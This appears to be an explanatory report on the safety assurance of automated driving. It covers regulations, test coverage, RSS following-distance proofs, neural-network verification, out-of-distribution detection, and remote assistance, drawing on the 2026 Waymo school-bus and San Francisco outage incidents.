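Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reported in June that China's mandatory standards would build on the global regulation and add more detailed technical requirements. China published its standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it covers Level 3 systems, which may ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which don't need a person to take over within their ODD. Since the global regulation requires several kinds of testing and a safety case, the Chinese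 standard probably requires scenario evidence too.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | Selected nominal, critical and failure scenarios |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Objection period runs to the end of January 2027 | Safety case and several kinds of testing |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Adopted in June 2026, with national action to follow | Safety case and several kinds of testing |
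| United States | The UN vote created no direct duty | None under the UN text without national action |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | Applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and all types a year later | Probably similar to the global text, in more detail |

### Factors that nobody listed

A coverage figure can't reveal a missing factor. Suppose a developer has covered every pair of values from the ten factors, but only with clean sensors. If the developer added sensor dirt as an eleventh factor with five values, the old tests would still cover 1,175 of the 1,375 value pairs, or 85%, without including any dirty sensors. Even if the developer had tested all 9,765,625 combinations of the original ten factors, those tests would cover only 20% of the combinations of all eleven.

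Official lists can have such gaps too. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected that the compliance tests in the draft EU rules did not systematically include wheelchair users or e-scooter riders. It accepted that, on paper, the principles for deriving scenarios should cover them, but it wanted explicit tests. In another proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the research group WMG points out that an ODD doesn't define traffic behaviour. Two cities could therefore match on every ODD factor even if drivers in one routinely cut in much closer.

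Developers can look for factors missing from the list by comparing recordings that have the same values for all ten listed factors. If the car fails in only one of two such recordings, a missing factor may explain the difference. Chance could also explain it, so the developer would have to repeat both tests.

### Equal coverage and unequal risk

Ordinary coverage counts every condition equally. Suppose a fleet meets ten conditions equally often, is equally likely to fail in each, and has been tested in nine of them. A failure in any of those nine would cause one unit of harm on average, while a failure in the tenth, an unlit road with pedestrians crossing, would cause 41. Ordinary coverage would be 90%, but the tested conditions would account for only 9/50, or 18%, of the expected harm.

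*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models such differences within a single ODD. The simulated car is either in an intersection or between intersections, moving faster or slower than 15 metres a second, and either braking for a hazard or not. Perception may detect a hazard on time, late or not at all, and the driving policy may respond badly even when perception is correct. In the paper's example, both safety and each component's contribution to it varied between these conditions.

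A developer can weight each condition by its frequency and likely harm. Chang and colleagues' test space includes a version weighted by frequency, but frequency alone would give little weight to a rare but deadly condition.

The weights are uncertain as well. In Popov and colleagues' recordings of human driving, vehicles started braking at high speed 2,870 times between intersections but only twice inside one. An estimate based on two events could easily be wrong by 70% through chance. A developer would need much more data to decide how many tests to devote to braking at high speed inside an intersection.

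### One scenario and its many appearances

A test suite can include a lane closure at night in rain without covering every way it might look to a sensor. Cones may be dirty or knocked over, headlights may reflect off the road, and water drops may sit on the lens. If perception misses the cones in 5% of these variations, a single test has a 95% chance of passing, and if it passes, the developer will record the scenario as covered.

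By the rule of three, supporting a failure rate below 1% would take about 300 runs without a miss. Repeating each of 45 pairwise tests 300 times would take 13,500 runs, which is practical in simulation but probably not on a track. The runs also have to differ in ways that affect the sensor, because testing the same image 300 times would provide no more evidence than testing it once.

A developer also needs to record which software version the tests used, because test results and mileage from earlier versions are weak evidence about anything a later update changed.

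### Linking coverage to failures on the road

Neither Popov and colleagues' model nor Chang and colleagues' calculations show that higher coverage leads to fewer failures in traffic. To test that, a developer would have to record its coverage before a release, then check whether each later road failure happened in a covered condition.

Suppose the covered conditions make up 90% of a fleet's driving. If 90 of the next 100 failures happen in them, the failure rate is the same in covered and uncovered conditions, so the coverage measure doesn't predict failures. If only 50 happen there, the failure rate in covered conditions is a ninth of the rate elsewhere. This difference could still be misleading, because developers may have covered the easier conditions first. A fairer test would compare covered and uncovered conditions that were equally difficult for the previous software.

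## Formal specification and what it can guarantee

A formal specification is a requirement written in mathematical or logical form so that software can check for violations. Coverage measures only how thoroughly a developer has tested the conditions on a list, but a specification applies in every condition, including those missing from the list and from the training data. For example, a rule that a car must always be able to stop before the object ahead applies whether the object is a truck or a kangaroo.

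Waymo's school-bus fault shows how this can help. The relevant rule fits on one line:

always: if the car has stopped for a school bus with its stop arm out, it stays stopped until the arm is back in

Engineers who checked simulated drives against this rule would not have needed to suspect a problem with priority vehicles or prediction, because any run in which the car set off early would have violated the rule. They would still have needed a simulated bus that waited long enough to trigger the fault. Somebody also has to write each rule, and the car that drove into the San Antonio flood would not have violated a specification that didn't mention water.

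### Deriving a safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formal driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash. No rules can keep a car out of every crash, since a car hemmed in on a highway can't escape a neighbouring car that swerves into it. RSS formalises five common-sense rules, the simplest of which is not to hit another vehicle from behind.

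Suppose one car follows another in a single lane. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes at b_max, the hardest braking the rule allows for. The rear car accelerates at a for its whole response time t, and then brakes at b_min, the gentlest braking the rule permits. It travels v_r × t + ½ × a × t² during the response time, and its speed rises from v_r to v_r + a × t. A car braking steadily at b from speed v stops after v²/(2b). The smallest safe gap is the rear car's total distance minus the front car's:

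d_min = v_r × t + ½ × a × t² + (v_r + a × t)²/(2 × b_min) − v_f²/(2 × b_max)

If the result is negative, d_min is zero. Comparing stopping points is enough because the front car brakes harder. After the two speeds become equal, the front car is slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

Suppose one car follows another, both travelling at 20 metres a second. The rear car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during its 0.5-second response time, then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The rear car travels 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres a second before it brakes, then needs another 55.125 metres to stop. The front car stops after 25 metres. The minimum gap is therefore 10.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 metres.

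When the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must start braking within half a second and keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it must not set off until the gap is safe. The proof that the rear car never hits the front car works by induction. The rear car starts with a safe gap. If the gap becomes unsafe, the required braking prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. The next stretch of driving therefore begins safely, and the same argument applies to it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of this part of RSS in KeYmaera X, a proof checker for systems that combine software decisions with physical motion.

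The minimum gap depends heavily on the chosen values:

| Change to the example | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or harder | 22.0 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Response time is 1 second | 56.5 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 65.4 m |

Assuming that a car can stop instantly would be the most cautious choice, but Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua say it would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set values such as the maximum braking rate, since each one determines what drivers may assume about one another.

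A car can also obey RSS and still hit somebody. If a pedestrian steps out against a red light when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS. The proof is about responsibility as RSS defines it, which is narrower than preventing injuries.

### A rule that only appears satisfied

The planner applies the following-distance rule to the gap that perception estimates. If the true gap is 35 metres and perception overestimates it by 10 metres, the planner receives a value of 45 metres. This exceeds the required 40.4 metres, so the planner continues as before, even though the true gap is 5.4 metres too short.

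If the front car now brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops 60 metres ahead of where the rear car was at that moment. The rear car needs 65.4 metres to stop, even if it starts its half-second response immediately, so it hits the front car at about 6.6 metres per second (24 km/h). Braking at 4.5 metres per second squared instead of 4 would have avoided the collision, so a car that brakes harder than the rule requires can tolerate some errors. But a steady 10-metre overestimate of the gap hides every violation in which the true gap is between 30.4 and 40.4 metres. The planner followed its rule correctly, so the failure is in perception.

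Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua expect ordinary measurement errors to do little harm, since a comfortable driving style keeps a car well outside the minimum distance. They worry more about missed objects and false alarms, and propose three independently built sensing systems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each system misses a danger with a probability of at most p in an hour, and raises a false alarm with at most the same probability, the chance that the vote goes wrong is at most:

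6 × c × p²

Here c limits how much more often two systems make the same mistake than they would if their errors were independent. With p at one in 100,000 and c at 1, the result is 0.6 in a billion, which meets the paper's target of one in a billion. The paper therefore suggests that about 100,000 hours of recordings would be enough to test each system.

That amount of testing can't establish c. To show that c is below 10 for a pair of systems, a developer would have to demonstrate that they fail together less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, this takes about 3 billion hours of testing. The argument for a low c therefore depends on physics, such as radar's ability to work in weather that blurs a camera image.

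### Why perception is hard to specify

The following-distance rule has inputs with clear meanings, such as a gap in metres. A camera image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels is a list of about 6.2 million brightness values. Networks are trained to detect pedestrians because no one knows a formula over those values that defines one. The formula would have to include the woman half hidden by her bin and a child in a Halloween costume, but exclude a life-size photograph of a person on the side of a bus.

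One workaround is to have another learned model turn sensor data into facts that a rule can use. According to *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), such models are often resource-intensive and brittle, and their outputs may not match what the rule's author meant. The paper's alternative applies rules directly to embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a network condenses its input. This worked well in robot manipulation tasks, but the researchers did not test it on driving. The rules are also only as reliable as the network that produces the embeddings.

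Researchers have therefore looked for properties that are easier to state than "this is a pedestrian". These properties can require detections to be consistent over time, a network's answer to stay the same when an image changes slightly, or perception errors to stay within a limit.

### Rules about detections over time

Temporal logic adds terms such as "always", "until" and "within two seconds" to ordinary logic. *PerceMon* (2021) uses versions that can refer to an object's tracking number, class, detection confidence and bounding box. A rule against vanishing objects might read:

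always: if an object has a confidence above 0.6 and is not at the edge of the image, the next frame contains an object with the same tracking number

Suppose the software tracks the woman with the bin for five frames, loses her in the sixth, and detects her again in the seventh but gives her a new tracking number. The planner then has no earlier positions to estimate her speed from. A monitor would flag the sixth frame even if no one had labelled the recording.

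*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) gives this example of a timed requirement:

∃id@x. (C(id) = car ∧ ◇(τ − x ≤ 1.5 ∧ P(id) > 0.9))

In words, the frame at time x contains an object classed as a car, and the system's confidence in that object rises above 0.9 within 1.5 units of time. The symbol ◇ means "at some point from now on", and τ is the time at that point. Checking such formulas is PSPACE-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every formula. The paper also defines a more restricted class.

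A rule that tracked objects must not vanish needs an exception for hidden objects, because a pedestrian who walks behind a van disappears from the image. That exception could also allow real misses. Perception still satisfies the rule if it labels the pedestrian "rubbish bin" in every frame. If it never detects the pedestrian, the pedestrian has no tracking number and the rule doesn't apply.

Temporal rules can also cover the car's response. Waymo's car lost track of an officer's order to stop once traffic hid the officer. This would have violated a rule that the car must stay stopped until the officer waves it on or leaves, because the car had recognised the original signal.

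### Proving that small image changes do not matter

Network verification starts with an image that a person has already labelled, which avoids the need to define a pedestrian formally. The verifier lets every pixel value vary by up to a small amount ε and tries to prove that the network's classification stays the same for all the resulting images, since there are far too many to test one by one.

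Most leading tools use bound propagation, which passes ranges through the network instead of single values. Suppose a neuron computes 2x − y, with x between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. If the network reports a pedestrian whenever this output exceeds 0.4, it reports one for every image in the set.

The ranges can also become too wide. If a later neuron subtracts x from x, the result is always zero, but a tool that treats the two ranges separately gets −0.2 to 0.2. Splitting the range of x in half narrows this to between −0.1 and 0.1. Large networks may need very many splits, and the tool may run out of time before it finds a proof or a counterexample.

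Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the problems that teams attempted that year. They include:

| Task | Parameters in the network | What could vary |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Five inputs describing the aircraft |
| Image classification with small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Every pixel value, by 1/255 |
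| Indoor object recognition | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Camera position by about 0.01 mm, or angle by about 0.00025° |
| Traffic sign recognition | 905,000 to 1.8 million | Every pixel value, by 1 to 15 units |
| Image classification with VGG16 | 138 million | From one pixel to all of them |

These figures describe what the tools attempted, not what they proved. The vision transformers were simplified and classified only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. An object-detection problem used a reduced version of the YOLO detector on images of 52 by 52 pixels, which have less than a hundredth as many pixels as a 640 by 480 camera image.

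The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main part of the competition, 1,493 with a proof and 1,082 with a counterexample. These totals exclude the transformer, traffic sign, VGG16 and YOLO problems, which were in a separate part. Under the stricter scoring, three of the seven tools gave a total of 62 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, so the reliability of a proof depends on the software that produced it.

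A year later, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still called network verification an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, and the benchmarks again included VGG16 and the small vision transformers. The competition also tightened its rules on rounding. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so an answer very close to a limit can change with the hardware or software.

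Robustness can also fall sharply as the permitted change to an image grows. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) tested two six-layer networks on dashcam footage, one for detecting objects and one for choosing actions. Of the five sizes of change tested, the share of test cases verified as robust was 96.82% for the smallest, 82.64% for the third, 6.21% for the fourth and zero for the largest. Both networks were more than 96% accurate on unaltered images.

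A robustness proof only shows that the network's answer doesn't change. If the network labels the woman with the bin as a "rubbish bin" in the original image, the tool could prove that the network makes the same mistake in every nearby image.

### From pixel changes to fog

Small pixel changes are also a poor model of weather. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, point out that a set of pixel changes large enough to include a night-time image also includes images that no camera could produce. They instead verified steering networks on blends of two simulated images from the same position:

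x(s) = clear image + s × (image in fog − clear image), with s between 0 and 1

The verifier handles one unknown number, s, rather than thousands of pixels. Ghalan and colleagues did the same for night and low sun. They used smaller copies of a larger network, with between 5,152 and 101,888 neurons, because larger networks take more computation to verify.

They also had to decide how much steering error was acceptable. The simulated car had 0.668 metres to spare on each side of its lane. For small steering errors, the sideways drift is approximately:

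y = v² × T² × Δδ/(2 × L)

Here v is the speed, T is how long the error lasts, Δδ is the steering error in radians and L is the distance between the axles. At 20 mph, with a value of T fitted to simulated highway driving, the limit was about 0.84 degrees of steering.

The method needed no further simulated drive to identify conditions in which a network trained only on clear images failed. Ghalan and colleagues also report that a network whose worst result came at an intermediate strength would have passed a check of only the recorded conditions. They say their evidence for failures between test cases is preliminary.

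The proof covers 133 positions in one calculation. Comparing this with the 10^133 ways to assign ten fog strengths to those positions exaggerates how much testing it avoids, because a tester who examined each position separately would need only 1,330 images. The stronger advantage is that the proof also covers every fog strength between those ten.

The guarantee applies to blends of clear and foggy images, and a half-and-half blend may not look like light fog. Ghalan and colleagues could not include rain, because the simulator CARLA draws it with a random element that two images can't represent. An established mathematical model of fog matched CARLA's images fairly well, but the network reacted far more strongly to the model's fog than to CARLA's.

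### Contracts for perception errors

A perception contract limits how wrong perception may be, without specifying how it must recognise anything. For each true state of the road, the contract gives the set of readings that perception may return. In the following-distance example, it might allow an error of 2 metres in clear weather and 10 metres in heavy rain. The planner would require a measured gap of 42.4 metres in clear weather and 50.4 metres in heavy rain, which guarantees a true gap of at least 40.4 metres in both.

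A contract has to meet two conditions. Conformance means that perception's readings always stay within the permitted set, and correctness means that the controller keeps the car safe for every reading in that set. Engineers can often prove correctness mathematically but usually have to check conformance against recorded data. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) points out that if perception breaks the contract, the proof gives no estimate of the remaining danger.

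Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) used the idea in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* to correct perception while the car was driving. A car does not know the true state of the road, so they reversed the contract to find every true state that could have produced a given reading. Under the example contract, a reading of 45 metres in heavy rain could come from any true gap between 35 and 55 metres. The controller brakes for the most dangerous of these, 35 metres.

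They tested this in CARLA with a car that kept its lane and followed another vehicle. The car used a version of YOLO to detect the other vehicle and a network called LaneNet to find the lane. The 54 scenarios combined three road shapes, six weather settings and three controllers. The controllers used the RSS formula for emergency braking.

| Perception | Safe scenarios out of 54 |
|---|---|
| Perfect information from the simulator | 54 |
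| Learned perception alone | 9 |
| Learned perception with correction | 42 |

Since every scenario was safe with perfect information, perception errors caused the 45 failures. The correction recovered 33 of them, or 73%, by changing how the controller responded to uncertain readings. The recovered runs took 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect information, so the car did not become safe simply by stopping.

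The other 12 remained unsafe. Miao and colleagues' theorem guarantees safety only if the states that the reversed contract lists for a reading always include the true state. They found from their logs that this assumption failed in all 12. They had learned the reversed contract from about 5,000 pairs of readings and true states, and it included the true state for 91.2% of test data.

The controller seems to have mattered too. With the same perception software and weather settings, one controller recovered all 15 of its unsafe scenarios and another only six of 15. Different controllers steer the car into different positions, some of which may be harder for perception. The 45 failures don't indicate how often such a car would fail in ordinary traffic, because Miao and colleagues chose five kinds of severe weather. All nine safe runs were in clear conditions.

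### What happens when an assumption fails

The main objection to formal guarantees is that a proof holds only while its assumptions do. If worn tyres limit the rear car's braking to 3 metres per second squared, it needs a gap of 58.8 metres, so a car that keeps a gap of 40.4 metres can obey the rule and still crash. The objection is especially serious for rare conditions, because fog that makes a road dangerous can also push perception outside its contract. All 12 unrecovered scenarios were in the four heaviest settings of rain and fog.

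Testing depends on assumptions too, especially that future roads will resemble the tests, but developers rarely state them precisely enough for software to check. A proof must state its assumptions explicitly, so developers can monitor whether they hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* derives monitors from its formal model to check whether simulated cars behave as the model assumes and report any counterexample.

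How much a monitor helps depends on when it can detect the problem. A car can measure its own braking during ordinary stops and lengthen its following distance before an emergency. It can't measure how hard the car in front will brake until that car is braking, by which time the gap may be too short. Fleet records are more useful for checking the assumed limit on the front car's braking. If 300,000 recorded hard stops include none above 8 metres per second squared, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than one in 100,000 hard stops exceeds that value, provided future traffic is similar.

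The perception contract is the hardest assumption to monitor on the road because the car has no true distance to compare with its reading. Disagreement between sensors, a vanished object or a warning about unfamiliar input can reveal some errors, but not those that affect every sensor in the same way. After a drive, engineers can use hindsight labels to find readings that broke the contract. They can then widen the permitted error or retrain perception on those conditions. At 20 metres a second, allowing another 10 metres of error would add half a second to the following distance. Retraining would be proactive if the readings that broke the contract came only from simulation.

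## Handling a condition that training did not cover

A developer can't simulate, list or specify every condition, so its cars will meet some for the first time in traffic. A car therefore needs a way to detect that a scene is unfamiliar and a safe response that doesn't depend on understanding the scene.

### Scoring how unfamiliar a scene is

Out-of-distribution detection gives each input a score for how unlike the training data it is, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The cheapest score is the network's own confidence. A classifier computes a raw score z for each class and usually turns these into probabilities with the softmax formula:

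p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_n))

Suppose a classifier gives a person raw scores of 8 for "pedestrian", 2 for "cyclist" and 1 for "post", and gives a kangaroo scores of 1, −5 and −6. The softmax formula gives "pedestrian" a probability of 99.7% in both cases, because it depends only on the differences between scores. The probabilities must add up to 1, and none of them stands for "something else". The logarithm of the sum in the formula's denominator also reflects how high the scores are overall. It is 8.0 for the person and 1.0 for the kangaroo.

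A method that relies on low raw scores to detect unfamiliar objects will miss many of them, because many score high. In a simple linear classifier, the gap between two classes' scores grows with an input's distance from the boundary between them. A gap of 3 gives a confidence of 95%, and an input twice as far from the boundary gets 99.8%. An object unlike anything in the training data can therefore be classified as a pedestrian with higher confidence than any real pedestrian was. Koopman writes that machine learning tends by nature to be over-confident on edge cases, and that detecting them is far from a solved problem.

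A second method measures how far an input's embedding lies from those of the training data:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the embedding, μ is the average for a class and S describes how members of the class vary, so D measures distance in units of normal spread. Suppose one number in the embedding measures how wet the road is, with dry roads averaging 0, wet roads averaging 10 and a spread of 1 in each group. A damp road at 5 is five units from both groups, so a threshold of 4 would catch it. But a network trained only to find vehicles is unlikely to encode wetness, so its embeddings of damp and dry roads may look the same.

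The third method compares the outputs of several models. If one model gives "pedestrian" a 99% probability and another gives "post" 99%, their average is 50% for each label. Two models that each give both labels 50% produce the same average, but they agree with each other, and the object may simply be too far away to identify. Strong disagreement is better evidence that the training data didn't settle the answer. Disagreement between sensors can also serve as an alarm but, as with fleet recordings, mistakes that all the models or sensors share go unnoticed.

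### False alarms over a day of driving

Researchers often compare detectors by their false alarm rate at 95% detection. They set the threshold so that the detector flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs, then measure the share of familiar inputs it also flags. If it flags 100 of 10,000 familiar inputs, the rate is 1%.

Road-scene benchmarks such as Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan apply this measure to pixels. In an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a rate of 1% means about 20,700 pixels wrongly flagged as unfamiliar. These would be easy to ignore if they were scattered, but together they would form a patch 144 pixels square, as large as a nearby pedestrian. The 95% is also measured on unfamiliar objects that the benchmark's makers chose, and the detector may catch a smaller share of those on the road.

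A false-alarm rate of 1% is a heavy burden in service. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, which drove more than four million miles a week, or about 190 miles a day each. At an average of 25 mph, each car would drive for 7.6 hours a day. A detector that checked the whole scene once a second would make about 27,400 checks in that time and raise about 274 false alarms.

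If every alarm went to a person, the fleet would send about 820,000 a day. Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time, so they would have about seven seconds for each alarm. If each car met one truly unfamiliar scene a day, only about one alarm in 290 would be real, and agents would probably start to dismiss alarms after seeing so many false ones.

Requiring the alarm to persist for three seconds would remove brief errors but do little about an odd shadow that stays in view. At 14 metres a second, the car would also travel 42 metres before responding, and the woman with the bin in the earlier example was only 40 metres away.

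### Familiar objects in a new arrangement

A kangaroo has an unfamiliar shape, but a detector that scores each object separately will find nothing unusual in a road worker holding a stop sign on a pole. This scene differs from one of a pedestrian leaning on a fixed sign in whether the pole is attached to the ground, a detail that may occupy only a few pixels.

A developer could instead build a detector that flags any combination of objects missing from the training data. But 500 types of object form 124,750 pairs, before counting their positions or movements, and most of the missing pairs are harmless. Flagging a cello beside a parking meter, for example, would not help the planner. A useful detector would have to identify which new combinations change what the car should do, and to do that it would already have to interpret much of the scene correctly.

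Detection also helps only when the car would otherwise fail to recognize the condition. The car that drove into the San Antonio flood had already detected the water.

### Slowing, stopping and staying away

Slowing down is the mildest response. The car approaching the woman with the bin needed 23 metres to stop, but at half the speed it would have needed less than 8. Slowing down also gives the sensors more time to get a better view.

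If slowing is not enough, the car can seek a minimal risk condition, usually a stop out of the way of traffic. In *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the self-driving truck company says that if no remote specialist answers, its trucks will, for example, pull safely off the freeway. In letters published with Aurora's, Motional says its vehicles move to or keep a safe position if they lose their connection, and Nuro says its vehicles come to a safe state.

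Stopping in a freeway lane can be more dangerous than whatever caused the alarm. Suppose a truck is approaching at 29 metres a second (65 mph), and its driver sees the stationary car from 100 metres away. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the truck needs about 128 metres to stop and hits the car at nearly 17 metres a second. If the car had kept moving at 10 metres a second, the driver would have needed a gap of about 65 metres to match its speed. Unless there is a wide shoulder, continuing slowly to the next exit may be safer.

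When an autonomous car stops on a city street, other people often bear the consequences. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* describes a police officer in Austin who had to leave the scene of a mass shooting to move a stalled Waymo. Sometimes the best response is to stop first and then move out of the lane. After a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, it came to rest in its lane almost immediately, according to the NTSB, and a remote agent later directed it to the kerb.

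A rough rule is to stop when q × H exceeds C, where q is the chance that driving on would cause harm, H is the size of that harm and C is the expected harm from stopping. If only one alarm in 290 is real, stopping for every alarm is worthwhile only when H is more than 290 times C. That may be true on a quiet street with children about, but not in the middle lane of a freeway, so a car needs different thresholds for different roads.

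Leaving the ODD safely also takes planning. If fog thickens on a freeway with exits 3 kilometres apart, a car travelling at 25 metres a second may need two minutes to reach the next one, so it has to start leaving while conditions are still within its limits.

A company can avoid the decision by restricting its routes or hours in advance, as Waymo did with roads prone to flooding. This needs no detector, but someone has to predict where or when the condition will occur. School buses are a good candidate because they run to a timetable. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, and Waymo declined, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo would have lost its commuter rides, but the halt would have prevented the violation at 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026.

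### What companies say about remote assistance

When a car can't resolve a situation itself, it can ask a remote human agent for help. Waymo says its agents respond to specific requests rather than watching the cars continuously, and that the driving system can use or reject their advice. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), about half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, and a specially trained team in the United States deals with collisions and the police.

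Senator Markey asked seven companies about their practice. Their answers, many of them summarised in the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, differ most on whether staff can move a vehicle:

| Company | What remote staff can do | Reported one-way network delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not given |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | 100 to 140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
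| Motional | Approve or suggest a path | 300 milliseconds to staff, 80 back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 milliseconds |
| Tesla | Drive the car at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | Give advice; some US staff can prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph | 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | Give guidance | 333 milliseconds at worst |

Waymo told Markey that nobody had used the 2 mph function outside training (Reuters, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026).

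Markey's office treats long delays as a serious risk and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it acknowledges that no one has established a similar limit for remote advice. A quarter of a second hardly matters when the car is already stopped. The wait for a free agent and the time the agent takes to understand the scene matter much more, and the network figures don't include either of them.

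All seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles need help. Motional came closest, saying that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. It attributes the change to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance. That is plausible, but the share could also have fallen because other requests increased. Motional adds that plans its staff review can become training data, so each request can contribute to reactive training.

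### Koopman's four conditions and the Austin school bus

Koopman argues that robotaxis can't yet operate generally without remote assistants, and that safety then depends on four conditions:

1. The car has to recognise when it needs help.
2. The assistant has to understand the situation, which may include events before the request, such as a "road closed" sign that the car has already passed.
3. The assistant needs enough time and control to resolve the problem. Understanding a complex scene may take tens of seconds, and company policy may forbid moving the car remotely.
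4. The company has to keep dangerous mistakes by assistants rare through training, qualification and monitoring, because the car often can't correct them.

The event in Austin on 12 January met the first condition but not a later one. The NTSB's preliminary account, released on 3 March, describes clear weather, daylight and a dry road. A school bus had stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

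The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car drove past the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the extended stop arms. One more car followed it, and there was no crash.

The car's perception was uncertain, but its first response was correct. The agent then made a mistake, and the planner acted on it. The NTSB's account doesn't establish why the agent was wrong. A poor view would point to Koopman's second condition, and carelessness or weak training to the fourth. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence contributed. Both seem less likely for an agent in Michigan than in the Philippines, though the location doesn't rule out either.

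The event also tests the companies' assurance that their systems reject dangerous advice. A car can easily reject an instruction to drive into a visible obstacle, but it is much harder for it to overrule advice it requested because its own evidence was unclear, which is why Koopman's fourth condition matters.

A car could still weigh the answer against what it has seen. Suppose its software gives a 90% chance that the signals are active, and agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time, independently of the car's errors. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is:

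(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 15.5%

That chance is far too high to drive past children, so the car should stay stopped and ask a second agent. If the car's own estimate had been 50%, the chance after a "No" would be 2%, which may still justify asking one. The NTSB's account doesn't give the estimate Waymo's software made.

Talk1370, an Austin radio station, reported that the NTSB had since expanded its investigation to include another illegal pass, on 25 March. In September 2026, the agency's account of the January event was still preliminary and included no probable cause. Engadget's *NTSB will investigate why Waymo's robotaxis are illegally passing school buses* quotes an estimate that the final report would take 12 to 24 months, which would put it between January 2027 and January 2028.

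### Hundreds of cars with the same question

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Many cars needed answers at the same time, unlike in Austin, where one car needed a single answer.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. But a car sometimes sent a request to an agent to confirm that it could go, and waited for the reply. According to Waymo's filing with California's utilities regulator (2026), lights began to fail at about noon that day, and requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m. Replies slowed, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m.

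Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The stops include ordinary traffic delays, so the total overstates how often cars were waiting for an agent. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently because it counted each stop as a separate vehicle. It also reports at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car.

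The consequences were serious even if most stops were short. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records that a disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and that others obstructed crews at two fires. Stationary Waymos also blocked public transport vehicles in seven reported incidents, delaying one by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of the two hours and 36 minutes on hold. The agency cautions that its records can't fully separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the outage.

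To see how such a queue forms, suppose 829 cars are on the road and each normally asks for help once an hour. Agents then receive about 14 requests a minute, and rarely more than 25 if the requests are independent. Forty agents who take 30 seconds per request can answer 80 a minute, which seems ample.

Now suppose an outage makes each car send a request after every five minutes of driving. The agents can still answer only 80 requests a minute, so each of the 829 cars gets an answer about once every 10.4 minutes. It drives for five of those minutes and waits for the other 5.4, often at a junction. The same agents could keep up if each car sent a request only once every 15 minutes.

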